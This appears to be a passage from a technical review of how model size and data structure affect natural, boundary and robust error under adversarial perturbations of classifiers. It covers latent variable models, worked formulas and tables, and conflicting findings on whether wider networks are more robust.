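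This experiment measures consistency with the teacher, whose labels may not match human judgement. It also perturbs the features rather than the pixels, and a permitted perturbation may not correspond to any real image. If the teacher only approximates human labels, it may also share a weakness with the model being tested. A perturbation that fools both would then count as a change in the true label, and the measure would miss an attack it is meant to detect.

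## How the number of parameters and the structure of the data affect each error

Adding parameters to a classifier can lower one of these errors while raising another. Vilucchio and colleagues show this for a linear classifier, whose errors can be calculated exactly. A linear classifier has one weight per input feature, so they add parameters by adding features.

### A model with hidden inputs

In their latent variable model, each data point starts as a list z of d hidden values, which are independent and normal. The true label is the sign of w·z for a fixed list of true weights w. The classifier never sees z. It sees p observed features,

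x = Fz + u

where the matrix F converts hidden values into features and u is random noise. The classifier learns its p weights from n labelled examples.

When p is at least d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden values, and the other p − d contain only noise. Each hidden value has variance 1/d, and the noise in each feature has variance 1/p. Increasing p therefore adds useless features but reduces the noise in the useful ones. When p is less than d, the classifier receives noisy copies of only p of the hidden values.

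Vilucchio and colleagues call the classifier overparameterised when p exceeds d, but they plot their results against p/n, the number of weights per training point. The model is relevant to neural networks because, when d, p and n are all large, training this classifier is equivalent to training the last layer of a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed.

The adversary can perturb the hidden values but not the noise, and a consistent attack must also leave the true score w·z unchanged. Any weight the classifier puts on the noise-only features makes its score more variable without giving the adversary more influence over it, so a consistent attack is less likely to exist. This weight also makes the predictions noisier.

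### Opposite trends as features are added

Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the errors after adversarial training, choosing the training budget and the penalty on the weights to suit each setting. All the errors fell with more training data. The best number of features depended on the amount of data.

They then increased p/n while keeping n/d fixed. Robust error and consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. Consistent robust error fell, and fell faster when there were more training points per hidden value.

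Natural error must therefore have fallen more than consistent boundary error rose. Ordinary robust error didn't fall, so ordinary boundary error must have risen at least as much as natural error fell.

A simpler classifier shows how this can happen. Multiply each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and add up the results to get the weights. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, approaches the same direction when the penalty on the weights is heavy. Write γ = d/p and k = 2n/(πd). For large d, p and n, with p at least d, the correlation ρ between the classifier's score and the true score satisfies

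ρ² = k / [k(1 + γ) + 1 + 3γ]

The furthest that a consistent ℓ2 adversary can push the score, in standard deviations, is

b = ε̃ √( (1 + γ) / [k(1 + γ) + 1 + 3γ] )

where ε̃ is the scaled budget ε√d. An unrestricted adversary has k + 1 + γ in place of 1 + γ in the numerator. The earlier formulas for linear classifiers on Gaussian data then give the errors. The table is a new calculation with two training points per hidden value and a scaled budget of 1, in percent.

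| Weights per training point (p/n) | Natural error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 23.2 | 58.6 | 64.9 |
| 1 | 31.9 | 25.1 | 57.1 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| No limit | 23.1 | 31.4 | 54.5 | 70.1 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The trends are the same as in the published results, although this classifier uses no adversarial training. In the first row, where p equals d, half of the variance in the score comes from noise. As p grows, that share shrinks to zero. The predictions become more accurate, but a given change to the hidden values also moves the score by more standard deviations.

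Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data. With one training point for every four hidden values, natural error falls from 43.9 percent at p = d to 37.9 percent in the limit, while consistent boundary error rises from 26.5 to 36.8 percent. The increase is larger than the decrease, so consistent robust error rises from 70.3 to 74.7 percent.

### The limit of very many features

Vilucchio and colleagues also state a proposition that both trends reverse as p/n grows without limit and n/d stays fixed, with consistent robust error eventually rising and consistent boundary error eventually falling. The proposition covers logistic regression with ℓ2 perturbations in both training and testing.

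The proof has ρ shrinking towards zero in proportion to √(d/p), so that the classifier drifts towards guessing. The rest follows from the density of signed distances to the boundary, 2φ(s)Φ(as), with a = ρ/√(1 − ρ²). When a is small, Φ(as) is approximately ½ + as/√(2π). Integrating over the negative distances, then over those from 0 to b, gives

natural error ≈ ½ − a/π

consistent boundary error ≈ Φ(b) − ½ + (a/π)(1 − e^(−b²/2))

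Adding the two gives

consistent robust error ≈ Φ(b) − (a/π)e^(−b²/2)

Here b approaches the scaled budget ε̃, and any further change in b is too small to matter at this order. As a falls to zero, natural error rises towards one half. The classifier loses some correct predictions that an adversary could have changed, so boundary error falls. It also loses some that would have withstood the attack, so robust error rises.

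The attack success rate moves in the opposite direction from boundary error. Dividing consistent boundary error by natural accuracy gives, to the same order,

attack success rate ≈ 2Φ(b) − 1 − (2a/π)[e^(−b²/2) − 2(1 − Φ(b))]

The expression in square brackets is positive for every budget above zero, so the rate rises as a falls. The table shows the four quantities in percent for b = 1, again newly calculated.

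| a | Natural error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43.6 | 36.6 | 80.3 | 65.0 |
| 0.1 | 46.8 | 35.4 | 82.2 | 66.5 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 68.3 |

Between the first and last rows, natural accuracy falls by about 11 percent in relative terms and boundary error by about 7 percent. Because accuracy falls proportionally more, adversarial perturbations can change a larger share of the classifier's correct predictions in the last row.

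Vilucchio and colleagues take the proposition to mean that the trends they plotted eventually reverse. But the plotted results come from training with ℓ∞ perturbations, and the proposition assumes ℓ2 perturbations.

A more serious problem is that ρ doesn't seem to vanish in this model. As p grows, the noise in the copied features disappears, so the classifier can recover the hidden values more accurately. For the classifier that adds up its labelled training inputs, ρ² approaches 2n/(2n + πd). With two training points per hidden value, this limit is 0.56, and the natural error levels off at 23.1 percent instead of climbing to 50. Logistic regression should behave in nearly the same way under a heavy weight penalty, which the proposition allows because the penalty can be any fixed size. The discrepancy seems to come from the proof's equation for the overlap between the learned and true weights,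 which contains a factor of √(d/p) that doesn't appear in a direct calculation.

The reversal is therefore doubtful for this model. The approximations above still hold for any series of linear classifiers on Gaussian data that approaches random guessing while b stays fixed.

### Checks on images and a small network

Vilucchio and colleagues checked the trends on images of digits and footwear, using a trained linear teacher. The random features of each image served as the hidden values, and the second model received a noisy version of them, with p varying as in the Gaussian model. They trained the second model with ℓ∞ perturbations and a scaled budget of 1, tested it on 1,000 images with an attack budget of 1, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

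Consistent boundary error rose with the number of features on both pairs of image classes. Consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of training points. The simple classifier above behaves the same way.

Another test replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer neural network of 256 hidden units, trained without an adversary on data from the Gaussian model. The data had 1,000 hidden values and between 1,000 and 16,000 observed features, and the training set had 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 points. The attack was PGD on the hidden values with 50 steps, five random starts and an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, or about 1.6 when scaled. After each step, the researchers removed any part of the perturbation that changed the true score.

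As the number of features grew, robust error and consistent boundary error rose, while consistent robust error fell because natural error improved. Neither trend reversed over the sixteenfold range. Even the smallest network had more than 256,000 weights, far more than the number of training points. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding features to an already overparameterised network, but not the effect of becoming overparameterised or of widening the hidden layer.

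### Conflicting results for larger networks

Researchers disagree about whether larger networks are easier to attack, and *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews claims on both sides. Fu and Chen argued in 1993 that removing nodes makes a network less sensitive to small input changes. Madry and colleagues found in *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks* (2018) that wider networks withstand PGD attacks better, and Borji replicated their result in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022).

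Gupta and colleagues suspected that failed attacks might have made large networks look robust. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on handwritten digits and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths and without an adversary. They attacked 1,000 test images per dataset with PGD and AutoAttack at a range of budgets, and used diagnostic software to check for six known signs of a failed PGD attack. They found none, and the wider networks had lower error rates under both attacks.

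These error rates cover all the test images, so they are robust errors. Natural error also fell with width, which could explain part of the improvement. But Gupta and colleagues report that extra parameters kept helping against attacks after they had stopped improving accuracy on unaltered images. If natural error stays level and robust error falls, boundary error must fall by the same amount. Wider networks therefore seem to have lower boundary error, at least at widths where natural error has stopped falling.

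They also estimated how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. For the fully connected and residual networks, this estimate was lower when robust accuracy was higher. A slower change would put the decision boundary further away for the same gap. But the estimate comes from sampled inputs, so the true maximum rate could be higher. A provable upper limit on the rate did not meaningfully improve with network size.

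The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement. Fu and Chen studied sensitivity to input changes, which, like boundary susceptibility, doesn't measure accuracy. Gupta and colleagues list Hassani and Javanmard's *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2024) among the work on adversarially trained models. That paper analyses regression on random features. Regression predicts a number rather than a label, so it has no decision boundary and no boundary error in the sense used here. The paper's result therefore can't settle whether larger classifiers lose more of their correct predictions.

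The latent variable model and the image experiments still conflict if we look only at boundary error, which rises with size in the latent variable model but seems to fall with size in the image experiments. However, a larger p in the latent variable model changes the data, because the classifier receives more features and less noise in each, while in the image experiments the pixels stay the same and only the network grows. The adversary also perturbs hidden values in the latent variable model but pixels in the image experiments. An experiment could separate these effects by widening a network on fixed data from the latent variable model and reporting natural error and boundary error at each width.

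### Data with few hidden dimensions

Extra observed features can also protect a classifier, if they repeat the hidden signal and the adversary has to perturb the features themselves. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove this for the Bayes-optimal classifier. In their model, a matrix W expands d hidden values into p features, and a fixed increasing function then transforms each feature. (They write k for the hidden dimension and d for the observed one.)

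The theorem covers two kinds of data. In one, each class is a round Gaussian cluster in the hidden space. In the other, the hidden values form a single Gaussian cloud, and the probability of a positive label increases with a weighted sum of them. W must have full rank, and the slope of the transforming function must never fall below some positive constant c. For an adversary with an ℓ_q budget of ε, where q is at least 2, the boundary error of the Bayes-optimal classifier goes to zero as p grows if

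ε p^(1/2 − 1/q) / σ_min(W) → 0

Here σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction in the hidden space.

The proof for two clusters and an ℓ2 adversary takes three steps:

1. Undo the transformation of each feature. A perturbation of length ε becomes one of length at most ε/c.
2. Undo the expansion by W. The perturbation now has the effect of moving the hidden values by at most ε/(c σ_min(W)).
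3. Count the correct points within that distance of the boundary. Within each class, the density of points across the boundary is never more than 1/√(2π), so boundary error is at most ε/(c σ_min(W) √(2π)).

Any perturbation within an ℓ_q budget of ε is also within an ℓ2 budget of ε p^(1/2 − 1/q), so the result extends to the other norms.

Suppose W stretches all hidden directions equally, each of its rows has length 1, and the features need no further transformation. Then σ_min(W) is √(p/d). With an ℓ2 budget of 1, boundary error is at most 4 percent with 100 features per hidden value and at most 0.4 percent with 10,000. The limit falls because the same information is spread over more features, so a fixed budget can change less of it.

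The theorem is less useful against an ℓ∞ adversary, who can change every feature at once. In the same example, the condition becomes ε√d → 0. This doesn't depend on the number of features p, so adding features doesn't satisfy it if the budget ε and the hidden dimension d stay fixed.

When the theorem applies, the optimal classifier's robust error approaches its natural error, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears in the limit. But boundary error doesn't vanish for every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of one that outputs the sign of the first feature and ignores the rest. Their lower bound on its boundary error is Φ(ε/√2) − ½, or 26 percent for a budget of ε = 1, regardless of the number of features. This is an extreme case, since the classifier is right only half the time on average.

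A more useful result covers linear classifiers on the two-cluster data with untransformed features. Their boundary error also vanishes under the theorem's condition, provided that the weights don't lie too close to directions in which the data never vary. Adversarial training produces weights that meet this requirement, without requiring W as an input. Weight in a direction where the data never vary can't improve the fit to the training data, but it gives the adversary another way to change the score, so training removes it.

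Javanmard and Mehrabi also tested the optimal classifier on images. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for real photographs or digits, so they fitted Gaussian models with few hidden dimensions to handwritten 0s and 6s and used them to generate new digits, for which the optimal classifier can be computed. Its boundary error under an ℓ2 budget of 12 fell towards zero as the number of pixels per hidden dimension grew.

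This budget is very large, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers computed the perturbations against a separate neural network and then applied them to the optimal classifier. An attack aimed at that classifier could have succeeded more often, so the measured boundary errors are lower bounds.

Real images also seem to have few hidden dimensions. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates of about 14 for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values. Yet AutoAttack changes every correct prediction of the undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the optimal classifier and gives only a weak guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks. An ordinary network may also respond to directions in which real images hardly vary. In linear classifiers, adversarial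 training suppresses those directions.
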